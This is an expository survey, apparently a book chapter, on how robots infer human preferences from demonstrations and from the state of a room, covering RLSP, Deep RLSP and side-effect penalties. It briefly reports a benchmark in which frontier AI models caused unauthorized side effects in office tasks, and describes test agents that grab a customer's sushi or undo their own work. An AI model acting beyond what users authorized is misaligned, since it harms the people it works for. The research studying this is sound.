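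Part of the trouble is that this teacher cares only about the robot's beliefs, not about the rug. Ho, Littman and colleagues corrected this in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018). In their later model, the teacher maximizes the ordinary reward plus a bonus proportional to how much each step increases the observer's belief in the truth, so the teacher now loses reward by walking on a forbidden rug. The model also explains why a teacher might go back and forth over the same spot, since each pass can add to the observer's confidence.

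### How people change their paths

In the first experiment of *Showing versus Doing*, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal, and others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, some routes were less ambiguous because they didn't lead towards another goal as well. People who were showing took a less ambiguous route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the others. They did so even though arriving at the goal would have shown the partner which one it was. They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

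In the second experiment, 58 people could step on orange, purple and cyan tiles on the way to a goal. Each color was either safe or lost them two points per step. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it wandered through several safe colors and sometimes looped between them. The demonstrators revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, but the two groups earned about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Although the algorithm is based on the assumption that people are just doing the task, it learned the rewards better from the demonstrators.

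People will even take risks to communicate something. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), 80 people crossed a grid with green tiles that could throw them two squares forward. Strong tiles did this three-quarters of the time, and weak tiles one-quarter of the time. Participants who had to show a partner whether the tiles were strong or weak made more jumps, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on a penalty square. Someone who thought the tiles were weak would have little reason to try to jump over a penalty square, so even a failed attempt is evidence that the tiles are strong. But a failed attempt only works as a signal if the partner considers what the jumper expected, and not just how far each jump went.

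### What an observer gains by knowing

The 2018 paper also tested observers. New participants each watched one of the 464 paths from the colored-tile experiment and judged which colors were safe. Half were told that their partner was trying to show them this. The odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times as high when the partner really was trying to show them, but only 1.14 times as high when observers were told so. The effect of being told was not significantly different when the claim was false, so it may have come partly from closer attention rather than a better understanding of the partner. In the green-tile experiment, 320 observers did much better with paths meant for showing, but telling them the paths were meant for showing made no difference.

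Intent seems to matter more when the event is puzzling. Ho and colleagues discuss a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman in which children saw a wooden block land on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The experimenter either dropped the block with an "Oops!", placed it there without comment, or first said "Look, watch this". The children then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds explored them longer, and tried more often to pick up paperclips, if they had heard "Look, watch this". The other two conditions didn't detectably differ, and three-year-olds didn't show the same pattern.

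The explanation in *Communication in Action* is that placing the block on the paperclips doesn't help tidy up, so a child who sees only a person tidying will treat it as noise. A child who knows that the experimenter wants to show something can explain the odd action and has a reason to think that the magnetism matters.

### Mistaking one for the other

A robot can therefore make two mistakes. The first is to take ordinary behavior for teaching. Suppose Dana walks to the window across the bare floor, without thinking about the robot. The probability that the rug is allowed should barely move, from 50% to 48%. But if the robot takes her for a careful teacher, it will reason that she would have walked on the rug if it were allowed, and the probability will drop to 14%. The second mistake is to take a deliberate detour for an ordinary one. The robot then ends up at 83% instead of 96%, so it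 is underconfident, but its estimate has moved in the right direction.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a similar example about grass and pavement, and prove a general result about the two mistakes. Let $U(\text{person}, \text{robot})$ be how well the two do together. A *literal* robot assumes that people are just doing the task, and a *pedagogic* robot assumes that they are teaching. Then

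$$U(\text{teacher}, \text{pedagogic}) \ge U(\text{teacher}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{doer}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{doer}, \text{pedagogic})$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot responds to a teacher as well as possible. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, gets at least as good a result from the literal robot as a doer does. The third holds because the literal robot responds to a doer as well as possible. Mistaking a doer for a teacher therefore never gives a better result than mistaking a teacher for a doer.

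This makes the literal robot the safer choice if the worst outcome matters most. It doesn't follow that the robot loses more by misreading a doer than by misreading a teacher, because the two mismatches involve different people. A literal robot could waste a lot of help from a very good teacher.

However, when Milli and Dragan tried both robots on the colored-tile paths, the literal one was more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. The pedagogic robot was more accurate with simulated teachers, so real teachers must differ from the model. Some may hardly have been teaching, since the teaching model better described only 70% of the people asked to teach. But simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy only to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's, so the mixture can't be the whole explanation.

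A more accurate model of people didn't help the pedagogic robot either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model that better predicts what people do can be worse for inferring what they want. Inferring a goal depends on how behavior differs from one goal to another, and a model can predict most behavior correctly while missing that difference.

The pedagogic assumption is more useful when the teacher is known to fit it. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) describes artificial teachers that earn an extra reward when their goal can be inferred from their path. The learners also practice inferring their own goals from their paths. Training both this way made the goals less ambiguous and improved learning.

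With people, a robot can consider both readings and use the behavior to help judge between them, as one of the simulated observers in *Communication in Action* does. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance that Dana is teaching, with $\alpha = 3$. If she makes the detour, that chance rises to 88%, because people rarely go out of their way over a rug for no reason, and the probability that the rug is allowed rises to 95%. If she walks straight across, the chance that she is teaching falls to 37% and the probability that the rug is allowed falls to 35%. That 35% is still too low if she was only going to the window, but it is a much smaller error than 14%.

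## An unbroken vase: inferring preferences from the state of a room

So far, Dana's robot has had somebody to watch. Suppose instead that it starts work while she is out, and finds a note asking it to take a parcel to the back door. A vase stands in the middle of the hall, on the shortest route. The note doesn't mention the vase, and nobody is there to show the robot a way around it. But the vase is still in one piece after Dana has spent years walking through that hall.

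Shah and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning starts from whole trajectories, but RLSP uses only the last state of one trajectory, which is the room as the robot finds it. It therefore has to account for everything the resident could have done before then.

AI systems still spoil things while doing a job. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 office tasks on which 11 frontier models caused unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

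### What one vase is worth

Suppose the robot considers two kinds of resident equally likely. A resident who cares about the vase avoids it on 95% of crossings, and an indifferent one avoids it on 50%. The Boltzmann formula gives these numbers if there are two equally long routes, one of them through the vase, and a broken vase costs the caring resident about 3 points (with $\beta = 1$). If the vase is intact after $n$ crossings, then

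$$P(\text{cares} \mid \text{intact}) = \frac{0.95^n}{0.95^n + 0.5^n}$$

This is 66% after one crossing and 96% after five. One look at the hall is so informative because a broken vase stays broken, so an intact vase means that none of the five crossings broke it.

The strength of the evidence from an unbroken vase depends as much on how often an indifferent resident would miss it as on how often a caring one would. If the vase stands to one side, an indifferent resident might miss it on 90% of crossings and a caring one on 99%. Five crossings that leave it intact then raise the probability that the resident cares from 50% to only 62%. If nobody ever passes the vase, it survives whatever the resident wants, so the probability stays at 50%.

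Vases that people seldom pass fall between these cases. Suppose the resident goes near the vase on one crossing in a hundred, and then avoids it at the original rates of 95% if they care about it and 50% if they don't. If the vase is still unbroken after five crossings, the probability that they care is 51%. After a hundred, it is 61%.

### Adding up every past

The full algorithm considers a continuous range of reward functions, not just two kinds of resident, and everything a resident could have done, not just two routes. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, $r(s) = \theta \cdot f(s)$, and the robot has to find the weights $\theta$.

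The resident, whom Shah and colleagues call Alice, is Boltzmann-rational. Her actions have later consequences, so the exponential contains the long-run value of an action and not just its immediate reward. Call the present time 0, and suppose Alice began acting $T$ steps ago, at time $-T$. Her probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ is

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$$

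where

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}$$

$Q_t$ is the reward of the current state plus the value of the state the action leads to. $V_t$ is a softened maximum over the available actions, and subtracting it makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no separate $\beta$ because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

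Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory, together with the probability of its starting state and of each outcome, gives the probability of one particular past. The robot doesn't know which past occurred, so it adds up all the trajectories $\tau$ that end in the present state $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

RLSP's model of how the room works already determines what traces each possible past would leave, so RLSP doesn't need a separate rule for this, as the crumb model does.

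To find the weights that make the present state most probable, RLSP follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that probability fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The last factor is the gradient that inverse reinforcement learning would use if the robot had watched that past happen. RLSP averages these gradients, weighting each past by its probability given the present state and the current guess at $\theta$.

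If nothing in the room happens by chance, the gradient for a single past is the total of each feature along that past, minus the total that the current weights predict from the same starting point. When chance is involved, a correction keeps Alice from getting credit for good luck.

Suppose Alice can cross the hall by two equally long routes, one of which breaks the vase, and the weight on broken vases starts at 0. The model then predicts an average of 0.5 broken vases. If Alice certainly crossed the hall and the vase is unbroken, the actual number is 0, so the gradient is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the weight goes down.

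Now suppose Alice was equally likely to have started in the porch, where she would never go near the vase. That past has a gradient of 0. It also makes the intact vase more likely, because the vase always survives if she starts in the porch but only half the time if she crosses the hall. The porch therefore gets a probability of 2/3 and the hall 1/3. The average gradient is 1/3 × (−0.5) ≈ −0.17, so the robot still learns something from the vase, but less than before.

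With this evidence alone, the weight would keep falling without limit, because a more negative weight always makes an intact vase slightly more probable. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a prior, a bell curve centered on zero that pulls every weight back towards indifference. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the weight settles at about −0.4 in the example where Alice certainly crossed the hall. Five such crossings, treated as separate choices, would bring it to about −1.2.

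Listing all the pasts is hopeless even in a small room. With five possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences of actions. RLSP avoids the list by letting all the pasts that reach the same state at the same time share a running total:

1. Guess the weights.
2. Work backward from the present, calculating how Alice would act in each state and which features she would go on to accumulate.
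3. Work forward from the start, recording the probability of reaching each state and the combined gradient of the pasts that lead there.
4. At the state the robot actually sees, divide the combined gradient by the probability, add the pull of the prior, adjust the weights and go back to step 2.

The result is a single best guess at the weights. Shah and colleagues also tried drawing many samples from the posterior, which would show how uncertain each weight is. This was slower and noisier in early experiments, and they didn't pursue it.

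### Penalizing change instead

A simpler way to protect the vase is to penalize the robot for changing things, without asking what anyone wants. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty for actions that cut off future possibilities:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is a baseline, such as the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. $R(s; x)$ measures how easily the robot can get from $s$ to state $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $|S|$ is the number of states.

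Suppose the robot can stand in ten places in a room with two vases, each either whole or broken. That makes 40 states, all of which the robot can reach if it does nothing. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only 20, for a penalty of 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only 10, for a penalty of 0.75. A cruder penalty based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline would be 1 in both cases, so after breaking one vase the robot would have no reason to spare the other.

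The robot subtracts a multiple of the penalty from its task reward. Ideally, this stops it from breaking a vase to save a few steps but still lets it break eggs when somebody wants an omelette.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. If the baseline is the room as the robot first found it, the robot also has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the robot took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

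If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, the robot may undo its own work. In another test, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back, because without the robot the vase would have broken. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step removes this incentive. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that it also removes good reasons to undo something. Their example is a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If wind from the open door will knock over a vase, the robot receives the penalty when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it again.

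Lindner and colleagues describe these penalties as a coarse approximation of what people want from their environment, based on the idea, shared by RLSP, that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. But a penalty doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless or welcome ones. In another of their examples, a system running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it would release a small amount of toxic waste rather than a larger amount of oxygen. Adjusting the size of the penalty doesn't help, because if the penalty is high enough, the system shuts the plant down.

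Penalties do have practical advantages, since they require no assumptions about who lived in a room or what they did there. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports success with a related penalty in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to simple rules. Penalizing changes in the robot's ability to pursue just one randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects.

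### Five small rooms

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three alternatives in five gridworlds. One robot followed only the request, another got a penalty for any change in the room's features, and the third used relative reachability, with doing nothing as the baseline. The RLSP robot added the inferred reward to the requested one. The researchers tuned how much weight each penalty or inferred reward had relative to the request.

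| Room and request | Request alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase: go to the purple door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train: go to the purple door | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples: no request | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version: go to the purple door and keep the train running | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
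| Batteries, hard version: go to the purple door | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase: reach a goal on the other side of it | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first room, Alice had walked to a door without breaking the vase in the middle. RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the agent went around the vase. RLSP also inferred a small positive weight on standing on carpets, because most routes to Alice's door crossed one. The two penalties also protected the vase, so this room shows only that RLSP can match them.

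The second room adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP put a negative weight on broken trains but none on the train's location, since a preference for one part of the track wouldn't help explain the state of the room. Relative reachability also avoided breaking the train, because the damage is irreversible.

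The apple room has three trees and a basket. The basket was empty when Alice started and held two apples when the robot arrived. The robot had no request, but RLSP inferred that apples are better in baskets than on trees, and the robot carried on picking. A penalty can't produce this behavior because it can only discourage the robot from acting.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious a robot should do this. Alice may have wanted only two apples for a pie, but a weight on the number of apples in the basket sets no limit, so the robot keeps picking until the trees are bare. The robot might also pursue a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a dissertation that develops this work, Shah concludes that the state of a room is especially good evidence about what a robot should leave unchanged.

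In the battery room, the train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery every ten steps. Alice started with two batteries, and when the robot arrived, she had one left and the train was running. In the hard version, the robot was asked only to go to the purple door. Under both penalties, using up the last battery counted as damage, so those robots let the train stop. The RLSP robot delivered the battery and otherwise stayed at the door.

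However, RLSP reached that result partly by inferring that Alice dislikes batteries. One battery is gone and the train is running, which fits Alice wanting to get rid of batteries almost as well as it fits her wanting the train to run. The mistake does no harm in this room, but in a house with no train, a robot with the same weights might throw the batteries away. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) deal with a similar ambiguity by having a person deliberately rearrange the scene while the robot's motion stays fixed, so that only the moved object can explain the change.

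RLSP failed in the last room, where the vase was far from Alice's shortest route to her goal but on the robot's route. Alice would almost never have come close enough to break the vase if she had acted sensibly, so finding it intact was uninformative about her preferences. RLSP gave broken vases a weight of almost zero, and the robot walked straight through the vase. Both penalties prevented this because they don't depend on where Alice went.

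The inference was reasonable, but the robot acted on a single best guess, in which a weight of zero can mean either that Alice has shown she doesn't care or that the robot has no idea whether she does. The samples from the posterior would have distinguished the two cases, and Shah and colleagues suggest using them to make a robot more cautious or to have it ask Alice.

The prior also contributed. A bell curve centered on zero implausibly assumes that people are as likely to like broken vases as to dislike them. A prior that favored intact vases would have been enough to make the robot go around this one, provided the detour was short.

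RLSP's successes in the other rooms are good evidence that the idea can work but weak evidence about how often it would, because the researchers designed the rooms to show the method's properties and Alice is fictional. They also gave RLSP a list of relevant features, including the number of broken vases. Relative reachability did not use such a list.

Krakovna and colleagues also expect RLSP to interfere with other people's actions, as in the sushi test, because it treats the room's starting state as the standard. The toy train example partly answers this objection, since RLSP left the moving train alone while the robot with a penalty for any change did not. RLSP looks for features that help explain the room's state, rather than simply comparing the room with how it was, and these features may or may not favor keeping things in place. But the objection still applies to things that people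 arrange to be used up. Dana fills a fruit bowl every week, and a robot that infers a positive weight on fruit in the bowl has a reason to move the bowl out of a guest's reach.

### Getting the history wrong

In these tests, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP the exact starting positions of Alice and everything else. A real robot wouldn't have that information, so they ran the tests again, treating every possible starting state as equally likely.

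The effects were mostly small. RLSP gave broken vases a less negative weight because, as in the porch example, in many of the possible pasts Alice never had a chance to break one. The weight on apples in the basket also shrank, because one or both apples might have been there already. The robot still avoided the vase in the first room, and it still picked the apples and delivered the battery.

The unwarranted preference for carpets almost disappeared, since it had come from a handful of routes that crossed one. The robot also stopped breaking the far-away vase. Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there to the black door went through the vase, so the unbroken vase became evidence about her preferences. This was lucky, because RLSP had no better information about Alice than before. The robot might still break a vase that no sensible route passes, from any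 starting point.

The robot must also assume how long Alice has been acting. When it assumed too short a time, it learned little, because one or two actions can serve almost any goal. The effect of assuming too long a time depended on the kind of preference.

Overestimating the time did little harm when the robot was inferring what to avoid. A robot that thinks Dana has crossed the hall five times, when she has crossed it once, will be 96% sure instead of 66% sure that she cares about the vase, but this overconfidence doesn't make it break anything.

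When the robot infers a task, the same error can reverse its conclusion. Suppose an eager apple picker brings in an apple on 40% of days and an indifferent one does so on 5%, and the robot initially considers both equally likely. If Alice brings in two apples in five days, the probability that she is eager rises to 94%. If the robot wrongly assumes she had twenty days, the probability falls to about 2%. In the experiments, RLSP got worse at inferring the apple task when it assumed too long a history.

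In the battery room, if the robot assumes Alice had 100 steps, the only past that fits is one in which she waited until the 98th to put the battery in the train. Hardly any reward function would lead her to do that, and performance dropped. Across the rooms, though, a wrong guess about how long Alice had been acting gradually reduced performance to that of a robot following the request alone, but no lower.

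Shah and colleagues caution that the method could have more trouble with longer plans, because its model assumes that the person has finished what she was doing when the robot arrives. If Dana is halfway through painting the living room, the robot may infer that she wants the stepladder left in the middle of the floor.

### What the method takes for granted

Somebody has to choose the features by hand. If none of them counts broken vases, no set of weights can penalize the robot for breaking a vase. Letting the robot consider every possible reward function wouldn't solve this, because one of those functions gives 1 point to the room exactly as it is and 0 to any other arrangement. That function explains the room very well, but it also gives the robot a reason never to move a cup.

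RLSP also needs a model of how the room works to distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. A robot that can recognize dust, but doesn't know that dust settles by itself, would have to assume that somebody put it on the bookcase and wanted it there. The robot can't learn these rules from one look at a room, so it would have to learn them by acting. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later replaced the hand-chosen features and the exhaustive sum with neural networks.

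The model assumes that only one person lives in the home. If Dana lines up the shoes and her flatmate kicks them around, a robot that attributes the result to one person will infer a mild interest in tidiness that neither of them has. But having more residents could make the problem easier if the robot knew who had done what. Shah and colleagues suggest that people in a home have different tasks but largely agree about what should stay intact, so a preference that fits everyone's behavior is probably about the home rather than one person's task.

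Finally, people depend on many conditions they did nothing to create. Everyone wants air with oxygen in it, but the oxygen isn't there because of anything people did, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots and a potentially important one for more capable systems. Worse, if such a system saw that human activity had steadily raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and reasoned as RLSP did about the apples in the basket, it might conclude that people wanted more of it.

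## A simulated cheetah: learning a skill from a single state

RLSP sums over every possible past. This is practical in a small gridworld, but not for a body with jointed limbs, because joint angles and speeds vary continuously and so there are infinitely many possible pasts. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner et al., 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which replaces the full sum with a sample of likely pasts.

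Deep RLSP was tested on simple bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, including the cheetah, a flat, two-legged runner. An earlier method, which learns from people's choices between pairs of video clips, needed 750 comparisons to teach the cheetah to run forward. Deep RLSP has to infer that running is the goal from a single state of a cheetah that is already running.

### Simulating backward and forward

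An ordinary simulation alternates between a policy, which chooses an action, and a model of the environment, which predicts the next state. Deep RLSP also learns a reversed version of each. The inverse policy estimates which action led to the current state, and the inverse dynamics model estimates which state the body was in before that action. Alternating between the two produces a possible past, one step at a time.

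The method works as follows:

1. Let the body move at random and record what happens.
2. Train a neural network to compress each recorded state into a short list of numbers. These are the features $\phi(s)$, so nobody has to choose them by hand. Train the inverse dynamics model on the same recordings.
3. Guess the weights $\theta$, train a policy to earn the reward $\theta \cdot \phi(s)$, and train the inverse policy on that policy's behavior.
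4. Simulate $T$ steps backward from the observed state $s_0$, ending at an earlier state $s_{-T}$.
5. Simulate $T$ steps forward from $s_{-T}$ with the current policy.
6. Shift the weights toward the features of the backward path and away from those of the forward path. Update the policy and the inverse policy, then go back to step 4.

The shift in step 6 is proportional to

$$\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s_t) \; - \; \sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s'_t), \qquad s'_{-T} = s_{-T}$$

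averaged over many simulations, where $s_t$ are the states on the backward path and $s'_t$ those on the forward path.

Suppose the only feature is forward speed, and the observed cheetah is moving at 5 meters per second. With invented numbers, the backward simulation might give speeds of 3, 4 and 5, which total 12. When the weight on speed is zero, running earns no reward, so the forward simulation might slow down from 3 to 2 to 1, which totals 6. The difference is +6, so the weight on speed goes up. If the new policy speeds up too much, from 3 to 5 to 7, its total is 15. If the backward path hasn't changed, the difference is then −3, and the weight comes down a little.

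Both simulations describe the same policy, but only the backward one has to pass through the observed state. A cheetah that moves at random will hardly ever reach 5 meters per second, and when it does, it must have been speeding up beforehand, so its likely pasts differ from its usual behavior. Under a reward that favors running, the observed state is typical, so the two simulations roughly agree and the weights stop changing. Agreement means that the reward explains the state, though other rewards might explain it equally well.

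### How well it worked

Lindner and colleagues obtained the observed states by training an expert policy on the true reward for each task and sampling states from its behavior. They compared Deep RLSP with two simpler methods. One only rewards resemblance to the observed state, using that state's features as the reward weights, and doesn't simulate the past. The other, an imitation method called GAIL, trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the expert's. GAIL had more information than Deep RLSP because it also received the expert's action and the next state.

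These are the average scores from one observed state:

| Task | Deep RLSP | Resemblance only | Imitation | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart (pendulum) | 303 | 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, run forward | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 | 13,236 |
| Cheetah, run backward | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 | 13,361 |
| Hopper, episode ends if it falls | 68 | 99 | 991 | 3,274 |
| Hopper, penalty if it falls | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 | 3,363 |

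Deep RLSP clearly learned something about running in both directions, but scored less than half as much as the expert. The pendulum result is less impressive than its average suggests, because the standard error across its three runs was 299. We would expect that if one run scored about 900 and the other two dropped the pole almost immediately.

The hopper is a single leg that is supposed to hop forward. The two hopper rows score the same policies under different rules. Deep RLSP's hopper hopped but often fell, and under the first rule a fall ends the episode, so the hopper earns no more points. The imitation method's hopper mostly stood still or toppled slowly, and collected points for staying up. Under the second rule, a fall brings a penalty instead of ending the episode, and Deep RLSP's hopper scores higher than the imitation method's.

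A baseline that rewarded only resemblance to the given state did better than Deep RLSP at running. The gap for running forward could be chance, since the runs varied a lot, but the gap for running backward is harder to explain that way. The state of a fast-moving body already shows that it is running, so rewarding resemblance to that state is nearly the same as rewarding running. The same baseline failed completely on the pendulum. An upright pole looks much the same whether the cart is about to catch it or let it fall, and telling the two apart requires some idea of how the pole got there and where it is going.

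These scores are therefore good evidence that one state can identify a skill, but only weak evidence that simulating the past is the way to do it. The backward simulation beat resemblance only on the pendulum task, and it seems to have done so there in one run out of three.

### Balancing on one leg and jumping

Lindner and colleagues were more interested in skills that are hard to write a reward for. They ran an algorithm that discovers varied behaviors by itself, and chose two in which the cheetah balances on its front leg or moves in big leaps. They judged the results by watching videos, since there was no true reward to score against. Deep RLSP learned the broad outline of balancing from a single state, although the cheetah's head sometimes touched the ground. Learning to leap took about 50 states.

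The difference comes from how many other behaviors could have produced the same state. Almost no behavior other than balancing leaves the cheetah upright on its front leg. Lindner and colleagues compare this to finding a house of cards in a room, which someone must have built. A cheetah in mid-air may be jumping, but it may also be running or falling.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cheetah is either performing the skill in question or running normally, and that both are equally likely beforehand. If the balancing pose is 100 times as likely under balancing as under running, observing it once raises the probability of balancing to 99%. A single mid-air pose that is only 1.1 times as likely under jumping as under running raises the probability of jumping to just 52%. Fifty such states, drawn independently, multiply the odds by $1.1^{50} \approx 117$, which raises the probability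 to 99%.

A household robot would have trouble collecting 50 independent states. It could look at the hall every morning, but it would see the same vase each day, so 50 observations of an undisturbed hall would give it about as much information as one.

### Speeds, blur and warm chairs

The cheetah's state also contains information that a room usually doesn't, since objects such as a row of shoes aren't moving. In MuJoCo, a state lists each joint's velocity as well as its position, so one state partly reveals how the body is moving. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their task easier than it sounds. A still photograph of a running cheetah would leave its direction much less certain.

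Some images do record motion. *Generating the Past, Present and Future from a Motion-Blurred Image* (2025) adapts a video model to turn one blurred photograph into a short clip, which can begin before the shutter opened and continue after it closed. The blur provides information about motion, as the velocities do for the cheetah.

In a room, the closest equivalent is the heat people leave behind. *Time-Reversed Imaging* uses general-purpose AI models to interpret the warmth and skin oils left when someone sits on a chair or touches a table. From traces thirty seconds old, GPT-5 correctly named the action, the object and the material in 78% of cases. An image model then redraws the scene as it was. The overlap between the main object's reconstructed and true positions fell from 0.89 after five seconds to 0.51 after three minutes, where 1 is a perfect match.

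The temperature of a cooling trace also helps show when it was made. In the paper's simple model, a touch leaves a surface 6°C warmer than the room. The difference shrinks to about 1°C after a minute and less than 0.2°C after two. From the temperature, the researchers estimated that 27 seconds had passed when the true figure was 30. RLSP has to assume how long the resident has been acting, so this kind of estimate would be useful to it, but only for the last couple of minutes.

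### Newer ways to generate a past

The weakest part of Deep RLSP is probably its backward models. Each backward step starts from the previous step's guess, so small errors build up. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reliability-Guaranteed Sequence Modeling* (2025) shows this problem in a maze, where a backward model generated some paths through walls. A model that takes longer sequences into account produced more reliable paths.

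Another option is to generate the whole past at once. *BiTrajDiff* (Qing, Chi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, which gradually refines random noise into a trajectory. The method is meant to enlarge a fixed set of recordings that an agent can learn from, not to infer anyone's goal. In the paper's simplest example, the recordings cover two rooms but never show anyone using the door between them. The program picks a recorded state near the door, generates a past that leads to it and a future that follows from it, and joins the two, so that some of the new paths go through the door.

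An observer of traces would need to use such a model differently. A path through the door is good training data if it is physically possible, but an account of what Dana did yesterday also has to be likely. The observer also doesn't know the total reward earned along the way, which the backward model takes as an input.

General video models are an attractive substitute because their training data covers far more of the world than a thrashing cheetah's movements do, but they learned from videos that run forward. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Video Diffusion Models Predict Past Frames?*, took the first and last frames of a clip of a dog walking forward, swapped them, and asked a model for a video of the dog walking backward. The model made the dog turn around and walk forward instead, so a history reconstructed this way would include a turn that never happened.

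Liu and colleagues corrected this by training on each clip in both directions, with a learned signal for the direction of time. But their model fills in the frames between a given first and last frame, while someone who finds a trace has only the last one.

### A single pose as a goal

Rewarding resemblance was only a baseline in 2021, but it has since become a practical way to control robots. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid that can adopt a pose from a single example, with no further training. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to a real humanoid robot.

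As in Deep RLSP, the reward is a weighted sum of learned features, and the goal pose determines the weights. But here the features summarize which states tend to lead to which others over time, so the measure of how closely a state resembles the goal already reflects how the body moves. Training also keeps the robot's movements close to recorded human motion. Li and colleagues removed the velocities from the goal poses, and the robot still settled close to each one. When they dragged it to the ground, it got up and resumed the pose.

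This result is much better than the pendulum baseline suggested, and it shows that a single state without velocities can be enough to specify a behavior. It doesn't show that a robot can discover what somebody wants, because the operator picks the pose and supplies it as the goal, which makes it an instruction. To infer a goal from a room, the robot would first have to decide which parts of the scene anyone cares about.

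A goal state also can't express every wish. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), which infers a goal state from one demonstration, notes that not all rewards are about reaching a goal. Dana wants the vase whole at every moment, but a robot that broke it and replaced it with an identical one would still match the final scene. Learning from images adds another difficulty. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) notes that two identical images get the same reward even if something that matters is out of view. A robot that stuffs the shopping behind a closed cupboard door may produce the same image as one that puts it away neatly. Giving the reward model a memory of earlier events can solve this.

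### From the simulator to a lived-in room

Deep RLSP learned from simulated experts that had trained at length on a single reward, so almost any state they were in was a fair sample of what that reward leads to. The state of a room, by contrast, results from people pursuing several goals at once and doing poorly at some of them.

The "human" and the "robot" also had the same simulated body, so the robot could directly copy the policy that Deep RLSP inferred. Dana's robot can't copy the way she reaches for a shelf. It needs a reward that makes sense for its own arms. The cheetah experiments didn't test whether the inferred rewards carry over to a different body.

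Random movement is harmless in a simulator, but a robot that used it to learn the rules of Dana's house would destroy most of the evidence. Lindner and colleagues thought their simple ways of learning features and backward models were unlikely to work for real robots, though they hoped better models would help. They concentrated on imitating skills, and mentioned learning constraints, such as not breaking a vase, as a promising further use. That use is probably more important for household robots.

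Lindner and colleagues give an example of a different source of error, which better models of physics wouldn't remove. A woman wants her messy room tidy but is too busy to clean it. A robot that assumes the room reflects what she wants may conclude that she prefers the mess, and might even add to it.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that she cares about tidiness. Someone who doesn't care has a messy room 90% of the time. Someone who cares has a messy room 5% of the time if she has time to clean, and 80% of the time if she doesn't. If the robot assumes she has had plenty of time, the mess lowers the probability that she cares to 5%. If it knows she has been too busy to clean, the probability falls only to 47%. Even if the robot correctly simulated how each sock reached the floor, it could still make this mistake, because it also needs to know her schedule.

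## A clean rug: one probability model for instructions, demonstrations and traces

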